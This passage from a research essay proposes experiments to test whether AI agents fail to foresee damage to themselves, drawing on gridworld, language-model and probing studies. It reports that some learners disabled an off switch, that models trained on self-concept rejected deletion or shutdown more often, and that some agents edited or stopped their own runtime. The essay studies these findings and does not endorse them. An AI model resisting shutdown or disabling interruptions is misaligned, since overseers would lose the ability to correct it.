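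Another approach measures surprise with a world model, a network that learns to predict what comes next. In *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2023), surprise is the distance between the model's belief z about the situation before and after it sees the new image x, given the history h:

surprise = KL[ p(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h) ]

KL is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The method flags an image as novel if the surprise is greater with the history h than with an empty one, that is, if including the history made the prediction worse. An experimenter could use the same quantity to choose a mushroom and an oil slick that produce equal surprise in the model.

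This matches how the objects look, but their effects may still differ in novelty. Measuring the agent's surprise over the steps after it touches each object would cover the effects too. But if the agent's world model leaves out damage to the agent, self-damage will surprise it more than the oil does, and weakening the mushroom until the surprise is equal would hide the blind spot the experiment is meant to detect. It is safer to measure surprise with a separate model trained on recordings of other agents, with both kinds of hazard equally represented. Matching novelty is harder for language models, because their training data may already describe almost any hazard.

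Equal novelty also doesn't guarantee equal difficulty, and Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge that their altered games have no common scale of difficulty. Experimenters can train new agents from scratch on each version and compare how long they take to learn. These agents should record the actions they intend, so that experimenters don't mistake a known flaw in the learning rule for difficulty. Using several pairs of hazards, from slightly to very unfamiliar, also helps. If the agents do worse on self-damage in every pair, a single bad match can't explain the gap, though a bias shared by all the pairs still could.

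## Tests with language-model agents

The agents in the grid experiments began with no knowledge of the world, so an experimenter could count everything they had experienced. An experimenter can't do this with a language-model agent, because the model inside it has learned to predict an enormous amount of text before anyone gives the agent a task. This stage is called pretraining. During a task, separate software shows the model a description of its situation and carries out the commands it writes. Pretraining changes all three explanations that compete with a Cartesian blind spot.

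A language-model agent that has read many complaints about a deletion command doesn't need to run the command to learn what it does, so a log that shows no attempts is no longer good evidence of an exploration failure. But the text it read may leave out an important fact, for instance that this agent keeps its notes in the folder it is about to delete.

A language model can do credit assignment in words, without any change to its weights. It can read the record of a failed attempt, work out that the trouble began in turn 3, and do something else next time. But *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested small models and found that leaving a failed call and its error message in the transcript made every one of them more likely to write the same call again. Telling the model not to repeat itself didn't help. Deleting the failed attempt and retrying was worse, because it restored the context that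 had led to the failure. A small model that damages itself twice in the same way may just be copying its own transcript.

Distribution shift is the hardest of the three to check, because nobody knows exactly what the training data contained. If a model avoids a hazard that looks unfamiliar, its training data may have described that hazard. If it fails to avoid the hazard, the training data may have described the hazard in different words.

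### Two models in the whisky grid

Gallego gave the whisky grid to two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The prompt described the layout, moves and scoring. It called the flask an "item" worth 5 points and marked it with a W, but did not mention that it would randomize 90 percent of later moves. Each run had three rounds of three episodes, and Gallego used three random seeds for each condition.

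In two of the conditions, the prompt never changed. One told the model to navigate to the target efficiently, and the other also asked it to reason step by step. In the remaining two, the model reviewed each round of three episodes and wrote itself new rules for the next. It saw only the rewards in one of these conditions and also received a warning for each dangerous step in the other. Gallego ran the same conditions on a programming task with five episodes per round, in which a plugin earns 5 points and corrupts later actions with 90 percent probability. The table gives the median scores in the last round, excluding the 5-point bonus. Both models had the same median scores.

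| Condition | Whisky grid | Coding plugin |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt | −4 | −8 |
| Fixed prompt, step-by-step reasoning | −4 | −8 |
| Reflection on reward | 44 | 43 |
| Reflection on reward and warnings | 44 | 43 |

In the whisky grid, one round of reflection on reward was enough to bring the score from −4 to about 44.

This pattern suggests that the model lacked information. According to the prompt, drinking was worth 51 points and the detour 44, so drinking was the right choice. Each call to the model started with no memory of earlier episodes, so under a fixed prompt it faced the same misleading description nine times, and reasoning step by step could not supply the missing fact. The model changed its route once it read that a plan that should have earned 51 points had earned about 1. A Q-learner that records executed actions would have kept drinking.

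Another of Gallego's grids supports this reading. In it, pushing a box into a corner did harm that the visible reward did not include, and models that reflected on reward alone mostly kept doing it. Models improved only when the feedback contained some sign of the harm.

### How much the models learned about themselves

The model wrote its whole plan in a single call, so it couldn't correct its course after drinking. With a fixed prompt it earned exactly 1 visible point (5 points minus 1 for each of four steps), so its plans evidently ran out before it reached the gold. Three moves remained after the drink, each with a 0.325 chance of going the right way, so such a plan succeeds about 3 percent of the time. An agent that could see its position after every move would have kept trying and earned about 24 points, by an estimate that ignores walls. Planning in one call made the harm larger and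 quicker to appear, and it gave the model no chance to notice its stumbling or adapt to it.

The record that the model reflected on listed the plan, the outcome, the reward and the number of steps, but not the moves that took place. A slippery floor would have produced the same record. A plan is also a list of intended actions, and Langlois and Everitt's result implies that even Q-learning avoids the whisky if it records the intended actions. The models may have learned only that plans through W turn out badly.

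The rules the models wrote fit this modest interpretation. After one round with warnings, Sonnet's rule was to treat W as impassable, like a wall. Gallego presents this as correct reasoning about the hazard, but the same rule would suit a pit or a fire, and it doesn't mention any effect of W on the agent's moves. An agent that followed it would also avoid W even if it had become harmless.

The prompt for reflection on reward "alone" also contained a hint. It included a question about which episodes had triggered safety warnings and an instruction to avoid dangerous actions, although every episode had a note saying there had been no warnings. The hint can't have been enough by itself, since it didn't help with the boxes, but it may have made the models quicker to suspect the item.

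The experiments used only three seeds, though the results hardly varied. Pretraining is a bigger worry. The grid has been public since 2017, and both models may have been trained on the paper or its code. Gallego replies that pretrained knowledge was not enough, because the models failed without feedback. That is true of the first encounter, but prior knowledge could still explain why a single round of feedback was enough. One bad result might lead a model to recall the puzzle from its training data, or at least the general idea that a tempting bonus can be a trap. The coding task looks less like the original but has the same structure, and software that corrupts other software is a familiar idea. A better test of learning would use an invented kind of damage, with no bonus to arouse suspicion.

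### The boundary between model and runtime

The models got all their information about the grid from a prompt written by other software. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI*, by Tim Sainburg and Caleb Weinreb, treats this arrangement as a central design choice. The model only produces text. The runtime around it, also called the harness, builds the prompts, stores memories, runs tools, enforces permissions and decides when to retry or stop. The model has information about these operations only if the runtime puts it in the prompt.

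Sainburg and Weinreb contrast this split with brains, where prediction, action and signals about the body's condition constantly interact. They argue that the split makes agents sensitive to small changes in prompt format. It also limits how well agents can judge what their actions will achieve, because much of their competence comes from records of what people did, not from the consequences of their own actions. Reinforcement learning doesn't remove the split, which is a feature of how the agent runs, but can weaken it as the model learns for itself when to use a tool, what to remember and how to recover from errors.

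This idea differs from that of Arbital's Cartesian agent, which exchanges messages with its environment but is otherwise out of its reach. A language-model agent with enough permissions can use an ordinary command to overwrite its own instructions or stop the process it runs in. Its architecture has a Cartesian cut, yet its environment can damage most of its parts. So the argument implies that the prompt will often lack facts about the runtime, not that such agents have a Cartesian blind spot. Missing facts about a distant server would lead to the same sort of mistake. Self-damage would be more common than mistakes about the server only if runtimes report less about themselves than about the rest of the world.

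There is some evidence that language-model agents lack information they need to protect their own memory. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context, and when the context is full, something must be removed. Xu, Li and Zhang (2026), in *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers*, point out that a model cannot reliably tell from the prompt how much room each item takes up or how much is left. Suppose the context holds nine small items that the agent will need and one item, four times as large as each of the others, that it no longer needs. Removing either the large item or four small ones would free enough space. An agent that doesn't know the sizes and removes items at random until there is enough space loses three needed items on average, while an agent that knows the sizes loses none. If removal is permanent, the first agent has damaged its own memory because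 it didn't know the sizes.

Xu and colleagues gave agents a dashboard showing the size and age of each item and the remaining space, along with a tool for archiving items in recoverable form. With these additions and no further training, Gemini 3 Flash solved 38 of 75 long tasks, up from 17. Part of the gain came from the archive, but the dashboard added to it. In a separate experiment, reinforcement learning made a model better at judging the state of its context even without the dashboard. Both results count against the practical-obstacle view for this kind of damage, since better information helped immediately and ordinary training also helped.

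Nobody appears to have published a direct reply to Sainburg and Weinreb, but some related work challenges the idea of a clear boundary. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, note that a language model retains nothing between calls, can answer the same prompt differently each time, and receives everything as text. They find it unclear, at least in the simplest agents, how to separate the agent from the model, the user's prompts or the environment the text describes. An experimenter who accepts this has to say which component counts as the agent before calling anything self-damage. *Critique of Agent Model* (2026) goes further and argues that true agency requires internal structures for goals, identity and self-regulation. Sainburg and Weinreb don't require these structures, and they regard the cut as a trade-off because the same narrow interface that limits the agent also lets people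 monitor and restrict it.

Other researchers accept the boundary and study what crosses it. *When Agents Fail* (2026) distinguishes the model's outputs from the actions the harness executes, and notes that one call to the model may lead to several actions or none. This is the distinction between intended and executed actions, applied to language-model agents. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that a benchmark score can't be credited to a model's weights alone if a redesigned interface changes what the same class of model can do. The same reasoning applies to blame for self-damage, so a test that compares models should keep the runtime fixed.

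Observations from practice rarely meet this standard. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026), a survey of agents that can edit their own runtime, reports that agents that changed the whole harness at once did worse on new tasks than with the original. This is self-damage in a fairly literal sense, but there was no equally difficult change to some other program for comparison. Stories of coding agents that stop their own process have the same limitation.

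### Do models know what they will do?

To foresee the effects of damage, an agent needs some idea of how it will behave afterward. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured how often twelve model configurations showed particular behaviors in nine evaluations, such as abandoning a correct answer under pressure, and then asked the models to predict these rates. A correlation of 1 between predicted and measured rates would mean that a model perfectly tracked which situations brought out the behavior, and 0 would mean that it didn't track them at all.

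| Whose answer, and about whom | Correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|
| The model about itself, from a description | 0.04 |
| The model about itself, with the exact test items | 0.24 |
| The model about AI agents in general, with the items | 0.28 |
| Other models about themselves, with the items | 0.35 |

The models seem to predict their own behavior from a general theory of how AI assistants behave. Larger models were better at predicting how assistants behave in general, but no better at predicting how their own behavior differed from that of other assistants. The only consistent effect of asking about "you" instead of a generic agent was to lower the predicted rate of harmful behavior by 15 percentage points.

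*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) had a more favorable result. It found that a model's explanations of its own answers were more useful for predicting its behavior than explanations by other models, including stronger ones. The two findings can both be right, because a model explains an answer it has already given, but has to make a forecast before it has an answer. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) raises a different doubt, that an accurate self-report may come from a stored fact about the model rather than from observing its own processing. A stored fact would be enough for avoiding self-damage, since an agent doesn't have to observe its own computations to know that it works badly without its notes.

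Models also misjudge what they can do. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models nine programming contracts, one after another, that each paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. Each model could complete about half the tasks. All the models overestimated their chances of success, and their decisions were roughly rational given those estimates. After seeing their own failures, the Claude Sonnet models and GPT 4.5 accepted fewer contracts and earned much more. GPT 4.1 barely changed its decisions, and its profit stayed near zero.

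A model might therefore accept damage because it expects to cope. This resembles the Q-learner's error of valuing the drunk state too highly, but Barkan and colleagues found the overconfidence in tasks that involved no damage, so it isn't specific to self-damage.

### Stating a fact and acting on it

A model may correctly predict what an action will do without the prediction influencing its choice. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies the model gpt-oss-20b in a grid with a key and a locked door. It describes three cases in which the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction and walked into the wall anyway.

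They also tried to measure the problem across 3,194 decisions. They estimated the model's beliefs about its situation from its internal activity and its preferences from its choices, then calculated

belief–action gap = expected value of the best action − expected value of the chosen action

with both values computed from the model's own estimated beliefs. The gap fell from 0.467 to 0.268 when the model reasoned before acting. These figures are rough, because the estimated preferences predicted only 29 percent of choices in new situations before reasoning and 45 percent after it, when guessing among four moves would get 25 percent. Still, the direction of the change fits the wall cases, where the information was present but didn't determine the move.

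In *From Knowing to Acting*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to knowledge of one's own limits. They asked 18 models which tools they would need for a task, and separately recorded which tools the models used. On tasks that required no tools, GPT-5 scored 94 out of 100 when asked and 59 when acting, while GPT-4o scored 24 when asked and 46 when acting. Relying on interviews alone would therefore have overrated GPT-5 and underrated GPT-4o.

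*Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) found that every strong system it tested erred mainly by failing to act on what it knew. Some systems failed to combine facts they had read correctly, and others followed irrelevant cues. One fast model read its situation almost perfectly, yet it improved by 16 points when the prompt also stated the next sub-goal. Adding facts to the prompt did not produce the same gain.

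None of these failures involved damage to the agent. If a model tells an interviewer that a command would shut it down and then runs the command, it may be making the same mistake as the model that walked into the wall. Such contradictions are evidence of a Cartesian blind spot only if they are more common with facts about the agent than with equally relevant facts about other things.

A further possibility is that the agent knows each fact at a different time. Perrier and Bennett (2026), in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, point out that a runtime can bring up every relevant fact at some moment without ever bringing them up together. Let p be "my notes are in folder A" and q be "this command empties folder A". Then

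p at some step, and q at some step, does not imply p and q at the same step

An agent could answer a question about either fact correctly and still delete its notes, because the prompt in which it chose the command contained only q. Putting both facts into that prompt fixes this. If an agent that values its notes still runs the command, missing information no longer explains the deletion.

Self-descriptions can also influence choices. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five models on plain statements about what the word "I" refers to, with no mention of wishes or goals. Models that learned to identify with their weights rejected a proposal to delete them 45 percentage points more often than before. Models that learned to identify with their running process rejected its termination 52 points more often. The first group accepted a shutdown 74 percent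 of the time if an identical copy would take over, but only 18 percent of the time if an unrelated model would.

These were multiple-choice answers about imagined situations, so they don't show whether a model would protect its weights in practice. They do show that two models may both be right about what a command does and still disagree about whether stopping a process harms "you". A test of self-damage should therefore name the component at risk and explain how losing it would affect the task.

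### The same hazard with a different victim

The missing experiment is a comparison in which only the victim changes. It could use a task like Gallego's coding plugin, but tell the model outright what the plugin does. The warning would come in three versions:

- The plugin corrupts 90 percent of the commands you write from now on.
- The plugin corrupts 90 percent of the commands written by the agent that takes over from you.
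- The plugin corrupts 90 percent of the commands that the build tool carries out from now on.

The bonus, the number of remaining steps and the effect on the final score would be the same in every version, and the model would always receive that score. Because the prompt states the damage, the model knows about it without exploring. Blandfort and Pawar also changed only the subject of a question, but their models made predictions instead of decisions. Here the model should predict the final score and decide whether to install the plugin in separate runs, so that the prediction question doesn't remind it of the danger.

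If the model installs the plugin equally often in all three versions, it has no special difficulty with self-damage, even if it is reckless in general. If it installs the plugin more often in the first version while predicting the scores equally well, it has the information about itself but isn't using it. Predictions that are too high only in the first version could reflect the flattering bias that Blandfort and Pawar found, and the experimenter should show the model its actual scores and see whether the error persists. The full design needs further controls, but even this simple test requires far more than three seeds. An experimenter needs about 200 runs of each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between installing the plugin 10 percent of the time and 20 percent of the time.

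## Control conditions and what each pattern of results would show

The three versions of the plugin warning differ only in what would be damaged, and comparing the agent's responses to them is the core of a good test. A complete experiment also has to vary the agent's experience, the delay before the harm and the novelty of the situation, because each of these can lead an agent without a blind spot to harm itself. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment with AI agents, but animal researchers have made its central comparison.

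In *Dogs (Canis familiaris) recognize their own body as a physical obstacle* (2021), Lenkei, Faragó and colleagues asked dogs to stand on a small mat, pick up a toy and hand it to their owner. When the experimenters attached the toy to the mat, a dog could lift it only after stepping off, and 27 of 32 dogs left the mat on the first trial. But 14 of 32 also left when they attached the toy to the ground, where stepping off didn't help, so the evidence for body awareness is the difference between 84 and 44 percent. Dale and Plotnik lacked this control in their earlier experiment, *Elephants know when their bodies are obstacles to success*, because they couldn't find an object that an elephant was unable to move.

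For an agent that damages itself, the raw rate of self-harm is like the 27 dogs. The more useful figure is

gap = rate of taking the self-damaging action − rate of taking the matched external hazard

### Sixteen conditions

The experiment can use a stretched version of the flask grid, with a corridor 30 cells long, gold worth 50 points at the end, a loss of 1 point per step and no discounting. A hazard that gives 5 points lies on the direct route, and walking around it takes two extra steps. The experimenter varies four things:

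- **Place.** The hazard is whisky, which randomizes 90 percent of the agent's later moves, or a patch of ice, after which the floor does the same.
- **Exposure.** The agent meets the hazard only when its own policy leads there, or the experimenter also forces 1,000 encounters.
- **Delay.** The harm begins on the next move or 20 moves later.
- **Novelty.** In the test, the hazard looks as it did in training or has a new shape and color.

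This makes 16 conditions. In all of them, the harm begins 5 cells before the gold, so the immediate hazard is 5 cells from the gold and the delayed one is 25. A walker whose moves are 90 percent random needs about 50 steps instead of 5 to cover the last 5 cells. Taking the hazard therefore gains 7 points and loses about 45. A light turns on when the walker's moves become unreliable, whichever hazard caused it.

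The conditions aren't perfectly matched, since a hazard near the start of the corridor may be easier or harder to avoid than one near the end. But this applies equally to the whisky and the ice, so it should have little effect on the gap. Crossing the factors also shows whether they interact. For example, forced encounters might help only when the harm is immediate, and an experimenter who started from the hardest condition and changed one factor at a time would miss that.

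### The boundary swap

Whisky and ice can produce exactly the same events. Suppose the agent sends three commands after taking the hazard, and the random draws come out the same in both versions:

| Command | Movement | Whisky: action recorded | Ice: action recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Left | Left | Right |
| Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Up | Right | Right | Up |

The two records have identical cells and rewards and differ only in the recorded actions. In the whisky record, "right" moved the agent right both times, and it always will, because the recorded action is the direction in which the agent actually moved. In the ice record, "right" worked once in two tries, and in the long run it will work 32.5 percent of the time. A Q-learner can therefore learn that its moves have become unreliable from the ice record but not from the whisky record.

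The boundary swap exchanges the ways the learner records its actions in the whisky and ice tests. Langlois and Everitt's results imply that a Q-learner should avoid whisky if it records its commands, and should walk onto the ice if it records the direction it slid. If both predictions hold, the difference in behavior comes entirely from what the learner records. If whisky and ice still lead to different behavior when the learner records its actions in the same way, the cause must be something else, such as their appearance or, for a language model, the words that describe them.

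The swap also affects which actions the learner gets examples of. Random moves provide examples of every action, much as exploration does, only when they are recorded as the agent's own actions rather than as slips. This matters for neural networks. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) trained pairs of networks on the same Atari data in the same order, with one network choosing the moves and the other only learning from them. The passive network usually did much worse, even though the data were good enough for its partner. More random moves by the active agent narrowed the difference, but randomness in the environment had no substantial effect. Experimenters should therefore make sure that the agent's commands include enough of every action under both ways of recording.

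The same finding complicates a version of the swap in which two learners train on one stored log and only the action column differs. This keeps the events identical, but if the learners are networks, both may fail because they learn passively. A table-based learner with examples of every action should succeed, so it makes sense to run the stored version with tables and the live version with networks.

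A graded swap would be even more informative. *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots* (2026) describes a robot that learns the shape of its body from images in which each region is labeled "self" or "other". Flipping a few labels added a phantom part to the learned body around a nearby object, and flipping more made the boundary between the body and the object collapse. In the corridor, the experimenter could record commands in 25, 50 or 75 percent of steps and executed moves in the rest. If the record is the cause, the value a Q-learner assigns to drinking should fall as the share of commands rises, although its choice may change all at once.

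Even if the swap succeeds, developers who want an agent to avoid only damage have to choose separately what it records for each kind of interference. In Langlois and Everitt's tests, the algorithms that drank the whisky left an off switch alone, while those that avoided the whisky disabled the switch. Each group treated the two situations alike, since an interruption also replaces the intended action. A Q-learner that recorded its commands in both situations would therefore learn to avoid interruptions along with damage.

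### Yoked agents, informed agents and positive controls

Each agent in the experiment has a yoked partner in a separate corridor. The partner suffers the same damage as the agent, whatever the partner itself does. If the agent gets drunk at step 12, so does the partner, but the partner's own flask gives 5 points and has no other effect. The experimenter should take the timing from a round with a different layout. Otherwise both might reach their flasks at the same step, and the partner's damage would appear to come from its own drink. The partner should also choose its own moves and learn from them, because learning passively would put it at a disadvantage.

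The partner suffers as much damage during training as the first agent but has no reason to avoid the flask. If the two agents avoid the flask equally often, the first one hasn't learned what whisky does. Frequent drunkenness may instead have disrupted its training and left it with a habit of wandering off the direct route.

Ye (2026), in *From Prediction to Self*, used a similar control for a small network whose actions changed one of the signals it was predicting. The control version replaced the network's actions with random noise that had the same average, variance and rhythm. Ye trained both versions to encode whether an action was under way, then removed that part of the training. The network that caused the changes kept 94.9 percent accuracy, while the control fell to 53.9 percent, close to chance. The result appears to come from a single random seed, so the exact figures may not hold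 up, but the comparison is a good model because it separates the effect of causing a change from the effect of experiencing one.

An informed agent is told the consequence. For a language model, a sentence in the prompt is enough. A grid agent can receive an extra input for each possible move, giving the chance that its later moves will come out as intended. This chance is 1 for the detour and 0.325 for the flask. The experimenter has to provide the same information about the ice. If the informed agent stops drinking, the original agent lacked information. If it avoids the ice but keeps drinking, missing information doesn't explain why it treats the two differently. A table-based Q-learner that records executed moves should keep drinking even with this information.

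Positive controls show that the task can be learned and that the experiment can detect a gap. An agent that can't reach the gold in an empty corridor shouldn't be in the comparison. Langlois and Everitt's learners can serve as reference agents. When the record contains executed moves, Q-learning should show a large gap and empirical Sarsa little or none. If both show the same gap, something is wrong with the hazards or the measurement.

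### Lessons from tests of object permanence

Psychologists have long faced a similar problem in testing object permanence, the understanding that objects continue to exist when out of sight. A child who fails to find a hidden toy may lack this understanding, or may be unable to reach the hiding place. To tell these explanations apart, Voudouris, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, gave children and artificial agents three kinds of task in a simulated 3D world. Basic tasks tested movement and simple choices. In one of the main tests, a reward dropped into one of several holes and disappeared from view. The control version of this test had shallow holes, so the reward stayed visible.

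| Agent | Basic tasks passed (%) | Visible reward (%) | Hidden reward (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children aged 4–7 | 98.61 | 70.83 | 69.18 |
| Rule-following agent | 98.54 | 58.00 | 3.85 |
| Dreamer 3 | 18.29 | 70.42 | 5.73 |
| PPO 5 | 5.28 | 4.58 | 3.13 |
| Random agents | 34.44 | 8.72 | 3.27 |

The rule-following agent approaches rewards it can see and has no memory of hidden ones. Dreamer 3 and PPO 5 are trained neural networks. Dreamer 3's result suggests that it lacks object permanence, because its success rate fell by 65 points when the reward was hidden. PPO 5 failed at everything, so its result in the last column isn't evidence about object permanence. Similarly, if an agent takes both the whisky and the ice in 95 percent of rounds, its gap of zero isn't evidence of anything.

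The general tasks are not a sufficient check either, because Dreamer 3 did worse than random agents on the basic tasks but as well as the children when the reward in the hole was visible. The most important control is the one most similar to the test, which in the corridor is the ice.

Voudouris and colleagues also paired tests that rule out different shortcuts. An agent could find a reward in a hole by going to where it last saw the reward. In another test, the reward rolled behind a wall and the lights sometimes went out as it rolled, which defeats that strategy. An agent could solve many of these rolling tests by going behind the largest wall, but that doesn't help with the holes. The rule-following agent passed 48.57 percent of the rolling tests, so moderate success on one kind of test is weak evidence. Moving the flask and replacing it with an unfamiliar object make a similar pair of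 tests for self-damage.

*Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) tested its method on artificial agents whose abilities were known in advance. "Achilles heel" agents had object permanence but lacked some other ability the task required. "Fraudster" agents lacked object permanence but behaved in sophisticated ways that resembled it. The corridor experiment needs both types. One agent could account correctly for whisky but often make steering errors, and the other could follow a fixed rule never to enter the flask's cell. If the analysis finds a blind spot in the first or good self-prediction in the second, the experimenter should fix the analysis before testing any trained agent.

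### An invented example

The figures below are invented. They give the percentage of test rounds in which two agents, A and B, take each hazard. Each row keeps the changes made in the rows above it.

| Condition | A: whisky | A: ice | A: gap | B: whisky | B: ice | B: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few encounters, late harm, new look | 86 | 70 | 16 | 86 | 70 | 16 |
| Many forced encounters | 78 | 52 | 26 | 60 | 46 | 14 |
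| Immediate harm | 71 | 31 | 40 | 33 | 28 | 5 |
| Familiar look | 68 | 12 | 56 | 12 | 11 | 1 |
| Consequence stated | 66 | 10 | 56 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Commands recorded for both hazards | 11 | 10 | 1 | 9 | 9 | 0 |

In the first row, the agents are indistinguishable, since both harm themselves in 86 percent of rounds and have a gap of 16 points. By the fourth row, B has learned to avoid both hazards, so its early self-harm came from inexperience, delay and novelty. A has learned to avoid the ice but still drinks in 68 percent of rounds.

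The three changes made A much better at avoiding a hazard that randomizes its movement, but mostly when the hazard was outside A. A's drinking fell from 86 to 68 percent, while its gap more than tripled. An experimenter who tracked only the drinking would miss the wider gap and might expect more of the same training to eliminate the drinking.

This is why the interaction between place and the other factors matters. Making the harm immediate lowers A's rate for ice by 21 points but its rate for whisky by only 7, so the gap grows by 14 points. If delay affected both rates equally, the gap would stay the same. For B, immediate harm lowers the whisky rate by 27 points and the ice rate by 18. Delay was therefore a bigger problem for B with whisky, perhaps because being drunk disrupted its learning.

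Suppose the yoked partners take their harmless flask in 71 percent of rounds, compared with A's 68 percent for real whisky. A then avoids whisky hardly more often than its partners avoid a free bonus. The final row shows the cause, since A stops drinking as soon as the learner records its commands.

Percentages can exaggerate or hide an interaction because rates near 0 or 100 have little room to change, so odds are a useful check. In the first row, A's odds of drinking (86/14) are about 2.6 times its odds of taking the ice (70/30). In the fourth row, the ratio is about 16, so A's growing gap isn't just an effect of the percentage scale.

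### Reading the results

The table below shows which patterns of results favor each view. If the formal-artifact view is right, no gap should remain under fair conditions, whereas ordinary training should leave a gap if the practical-obstacle view is right.

| Pattern | Most likely reading | Which view it favors |
|---|---|---|
| The gap closes with more exposure | The agent had too little experience of self-damage | Neither |
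| Both hazards get equally worse with delay | Credit assignment is difficult in general | Neither; formal artifact if the agent avoids both when harm is immediate |
| The agent fails on both when they look new | Distribution shift | Neither; formal artifact if it avoids both when they look familiar |
| The gap survives all three changes and closes on the swap | Blind spot caused by what the learner records | Practical obstacle, with a cheap repair |
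| A different update rule removes the gap | Blind spot caused by the learning rule | Practical obstacle, but only for agents trained with that rule |
| The agent predicts the damage and acts anyway | It accepts the cost, or its choices don't use the prediction | Neither; practical obstacle if it uses equally good predictions about ice |
| It predicts damage to a copy but not to itself | It doesn't apply what it knows to its own case | Practical obstacle if feedback doesn't correct it and it costs reward |
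| It takes both hazards in every condition | General incompetence or a faulty test | Neither |

The fourth and fifth patterns count against the formal-artifact view, because a trained agent has failed under fair conditions. The seriousness of the obstacle depends on how developers build their agents. A gap that appears only with one-step Q-learning, and only when the record contains executed moves, is a reason to check a robot's software but not to worry about systems trained in other ways. The problem would be much harder if the gap persisted after the swap and under several learning rules. An experimenter should then look for a remaining mismatch between the hazards before concluding that agents have a general difficulty with themselves.

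If an agent predicts the damage from drinking and drinks anyway, the experimenter should first calculate whether drinking is worth it. In the corridor, drinking loses the agent about 38 points overall, so a well-informed agent with no other goals shouldn't do it. The experimenter should then compare the agent's predictions for the drink with its predictions for the ice. An agent that predicts both harms accurately but avoids only the ice has a blind spot in how it chooses.

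The pattern with the copy is the closest to what Bensinger's critic expected of AIXI, which could watch other machines break and learn nothing about itself. To test for it, the experimenter shows the agent an identical agent drinking, asks for or reads out the first agent's prediction of the copy's score, and then does the same for the first agent's own score. The two predictions should match if the agents have the same policy and start in the same place. As in the plugin test, an agent that predicts too high a score for itself may only have a bias in its own favor, which feedback on its actual scores could correct.

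### Probes and changes to internal self-models

A grid agent can't answer questions, so we have to examine its internal activity to find out what it predicts. We can do this with a probe, a small classifier that learns to read a property from a network's activity. In the corridor, we could train a probe on the activity of a sober agent heading to the flask, and test whether the probe can predict if the agent's later moves will come out as intended.

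A probe can succeed by learning the answer itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, therefore also train it on random labels, which it can only memorize. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for studying networks' internal workings, gives the resulting measure:

selectivity = accuracy on the real property − accuracy on the random labels

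If a probe reaches 92 percent accuracy on drunkenness and 88 percent on random labels, its selectivity is only 4 points, so the 92 percent is poor evidence that the network represents drunkenness.

A network may also represent something without using it. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) tested in three steps whether an agent used what it represented. The agent played Sokoban, a puzzle in which one wrong push of a box can make the level unsolvable.

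1. They trained probes to read where the agent would later walk and push boxes, and compared them with probes that received only the picture of the board. The probes on the agent's activity did far better.
2. They watched the plans form, and saw the agent drop routes that didn't work.
3. They added the probes' patterns to the network's activity to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

When the researchers changed the last layer, the agent took the longer walking route in 98.8 percent of cases and the longer route for a box in 80.6 percent. Random patterns of similar strength had the same effect in 27.8 and 4.1 percent of cases. The comparison is necessary because even an arbitrary disturbance often changed the agent's walking route. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) later read a Sokoban agent's plan directly from parts of its network, which removes the worry that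 a probe, rather than the agent, computed the plan.

The same method could distinguish the two explanations for why an agent drinks. If adding the pattern for "my moves will fail" makes a sober agent avoid the flask, its choices depend on that prediction, and it was drinking because it didn't make it. If the pattern is already present and strengthening it changes nothing, the agent's choices don't depend on it. The experimenter should repeat the test with the pattern for "the floor will slip".

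A probe that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because an agent might take damage into account without representing that it is damaged in a form the probe can read. Ye's network compensated for its own actions when predicting, yet a probe detected only 12.3 percent of the moments just after the network had acted. Adding an input that tracked recent actions raised this to 56.5 percent.

Experimenters can also remove a self-model they built in. Wilterson and Graziano (2021), in *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent*, trained a Q-learning network to catch a falling ball in a picture that was noisy except inside a small movable window. A separate map showed where the window was. With this map, the network scored about 3.5 out of 5 for keeping the window on the ball. Blanking the map during the test greatly reduced the score, but training had included no blank maps, so distribution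 shift could explain some of the loss. A network trained without the map, which avoids that problem, scored only about 0.4.

The clear patch in the noisy picture already showed where the window was, so the second network had this information, but in a less convenient form. Wilterson and Graziano acknowledge that more training or a larger network might have eliminated the difference. They ran each version five times. They did not test what happens when the agent loses an equally useful map of something outside itself, so we can't tell whether the network needed a model of itself in particular or just a clearer representation of any important fact.

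Tomaszewski (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, comes closest to testing knowledge of self-damage. Tomaszewski disabled a network's components one or two at a time and trained a second program to predict how much disabling them would matter. Shuffling the recorded consequences among the pairs raised the prediction error from 0.0138 to 0.0740, so the predictions depended on the match between each pair and its effect. Tomaszewski then had the system choose which pair to disable, either using or ignoring the same trained predictor. On a scale from 0 for the best choice to 1 for the worst, the average loss was 0.26 with the predictions and 0.38 without them.

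That second comparison holds knowledge constant and changes only whether it influences action, as the sixth pattern in the table requires. However, adding up the effects of disabling each component alone did about as well as the learned predictor, so good choices about damage to oneself don't prove that an agent has a sophisticated self-model.

### Damage with no external match

The design depends on comparing self-damage with an equally bad external hazard, and some kinds of self-damage, such as the memory loss from Miles's soap, have no external equivalent.

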